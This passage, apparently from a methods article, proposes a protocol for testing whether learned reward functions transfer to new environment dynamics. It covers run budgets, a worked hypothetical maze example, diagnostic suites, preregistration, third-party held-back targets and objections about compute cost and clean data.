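Cutting the seeds saves two thirds of the runs at almost no cost, so it is the obvious first economy for a claim about a method in general. A few repeated runs in the source are still worth keeping, to measure how much training luck matters. For narrower claims, other cuts make more sense:

| Claim | Cut first | What remains | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
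| The method usually produces rewards that transfer | seeds | 10 rewards × 2 learners × 12 environments | 240 |
| This particular reward transfers | rewards | 2 learners × 12 environments × 3 seeds | 72 |
| The method's rewards work in one known new environment | targets | 10 rewards × 2 learners × 2 environments × 3 seeds | 120 |
| The method's rewards work when SAC does the retraining | learners | 10 rewards × 12 environments × 3 seeds | 360 |
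| This reward, trained with SAC, rarely fails in the family | rewards, learners and seeds | 60 environments | 60 |

The last claim needs far more targets than the full design has. Even if the reward succeeds on all eight random targets, a failure rate as high as 31% is still compatible with that result at the 95% level. To bring that limit below 5%, the reward has to succeed on 59 random targets out of 59.

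### Reading a hypothetical result

Imagine that a team runs the full protocol on mazes with moved walls and gets these average gaps, in points out of 100:

| | Source | Small changes (3 mazes) | Medium (3 mazes) | Large (2 mazes) | Chosen (3 mazes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards, SAC | 4 | 5 | 12 | 38 | 61 |
| Learned rewards, PPO | 6 | 8 | 15 | 41 | 63 |
| GAIL discriminators, SAC | 30 | 34 | 47 | 80 | 85 |
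| Copied policy | 2 | 6 | 48 | 90 | 88 |
| Constant reward | 97 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

The source column shows that the learned rewards can train new policies, so the losses in the columns to its right come mainly from the changes. The results under small changes are not evidence of transfer, because the copied policy does about as well as policies trained on the learned rewards.

The medium changes do provide evidence. Suppose the gaps in the three mazes are 5, 10 and 21 points for the learned rewards with SAC, and 30, 52 and 62 for the copied policy. The learned rewards then do better by 25, 42 and 41 points, an average of 36, with a 95% interval of 12 to 60 for mazes of this kind. The team can therefore claim that its rewards beat copying after medium changes. It can't claim that they lose at most 15 points, because their average gap is 12 points with a 95% interval of about ± 20.

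If one of the ten rewards lost 55 points on average in the medium mazes and the other nine lost about 7, the average loss would still be 12. Nine successes in ten are compatible at the 95% level with a method that works only 61% of the time, so a user should retrain and check each new reward before relying on it.

The large and chosen mazes show that the rewards are not disentangled for the whole family. PPO and SAC give very similar results, so a quirk of one learner is unlikely to be the cause. A fair conclusion is that in this generator's mazes with two to four moved walls, rewards from this method usually train better policies than copying does, but they fail in some larger or specially chosen mazes. This conclusion does not cover slippery floors, other robots or human demonstrations.

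If the source gap had been 40 instead of 4, the same scores in the medium mazes would be puzzling. A reward that trains poor policies in the source maze and good ones in the new mazes may be easier for the learner to follow in the new mazes. The team would have to investigate that possibility before making any claim about transfer.

### Diagnostic suites, preregistration and held-back targets

Researchers have already used parts of this protocol. Freire and colleagues proposed that a diagnostic task should test one ability, be as simple as possible and belong to a suite that covers many abilities. Their ten tasks cover issues such as noise, exploration and early endings, with 15 seeds per algorithm. In a task that requires following a curve, one implementation of AIRL performed almost as well as the expert, while another did worse than random. A quick test like this could have revealed some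 of AIRL's problems before anyone ran the transfer experiments on an ant with disabled legs.

The suite's design goals include robustness to changed dynamics, but none of the ten tasks freezes a reward and then changes the dynamics. InitShift changes only the starting point. Another task, RiskyPath, would be easy to adapt. The agent can reach a goal by a safe two-step route, or by a shortcut that leads half the time to a state with a reward of −100. An expert takes the safe route. If the shortcut later becomes reliable, an agent optimising a reward attached to the states will take it, but an agent optimising a reward that penalises the shortcut action will still avoid it. An experimenter could run this test in seconds and would know exactly what caused a failure.

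*MAGICAL*, the benchmark with coloured blocks, would be a natural basis for larger tests, but someone would still need to add the retraining stage.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the results. *Does Latent Context Help?* reports a preregistered experiment that hid some of the models' inputs to find out whether differences between ships came from hidden preferences or from visible conditions. That experiment concerns which inputs the reward needs rather than new dynamics, but preregistration would also suit a transfer test. The researchers would publish the maze generator, the number of targets and the gap that counts as a failure before they start training.

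The Arctic study also kept its test ships separate, training on 134 ships, validating on 20 and testing on 41 others. It tested on a further 168 voyages from the final months of ships in the training data. Keeping the 41 ships out of training stops a model from memorising them, but the researchers still had all the data. A third party holding the test data would add protection against the researchers' own choices.

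For a maze test, the third party could draw the targets and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the targets later. The team would send its ten frozen rewards, and the third party would retrain on them with the agreed learners. If the gap were 5 points in public mazes and 25 in hidden ones of the same size, the team would probably have fitted its method to the public mazes.

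The third party has to limit the number of submissions. With the invented spreads from the budget, luck in learning ten rewards shifts a method's average by about 13 points. If a team submitted 20 equally good versions of a method, the best would look about 24 points better than it was. Hiding the targets doesn't prevent this, because the team can pick the luckiest submission without seeing the targets.

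### Objections

Computing time is a weak objection to the protocol for small simulated tasks. The final experiments in *MAVRL* used about 270,000 CPU-hours. One reward-learning run in LunarLander, including retraining, took about 15 minutes, or about one CPU-hour if it used all four of its processor cores. At that rate, the whole protocol would take about 1,300 CPU-hours, half a percent of what the final experiments used. In one part of that work, tuning the settings for a single combination of feedback types in LunarLander took 125 to 200 trials with ten seeds each. That is 1,250 to 2,000 runs, about as many as the whole protocol, so small laboratories could make room for a better transfer test by tuning less.

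The objection is stronger for complex robots. If each run took ten hours on four cores, the protocol would need about 54,000 CPU-hours. On physical robots, 1,344 training runs are infeasible. A sensible compromise is to run the full protocol in simulation, then check one or two of its predictions on the robot.

A more serious difficulty is that the protocol needs a true reward, while people learn rewards mainly for tasks where nobody can write one down. The protocol therefore tests the method on substitute tasks. Some of these should have true rewards with several parts, such as progress, effort and damage, because a method can do well at "run forwards" for reasons that don't apply to kitchen tasks.

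The data in such tests are also unusually clean, because they usually come from a program that follows the assumed model of behaviour. In *MAVRL*, which used a gridworld with a cliff, policies trained on rewards learned from four kinds of feedback scored 100. When the demonstrations were much noisier than the model assumed, the score fell to 38, even though the other three kinds of feedback were unchanged. A transfer test should therefore repeat some of its runs with a demonstrator who breaks the model's assumptions. Otherwise, the gaps it measures are probably smaller than users would see with human data.

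Some of the checks still work without a true reward. A team can retrain in the source environment and ask people to judge the resulting behaviour, or look for environments where two learned rewards lead to different policies. These checks can expose a bad reward, but they can't measure the transfer gap.

Finally, any popular test influences the methods that people build. Freire and colleagues used their own suite to compare three modifications of a preference-learning algorithm, which is what a diagnostic suite is for. Once a team has used the suite to choose a modification, however, its score there is no longer an independent test. Fresh random targets help only up to a point, because people can tune methods to a generator as well as to individual mazes. The practical answer is to keep public tasks for development and to change the hidden family from time to time, for instance from moved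 walls to slippery floors. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a test that people can't build methods to pass.
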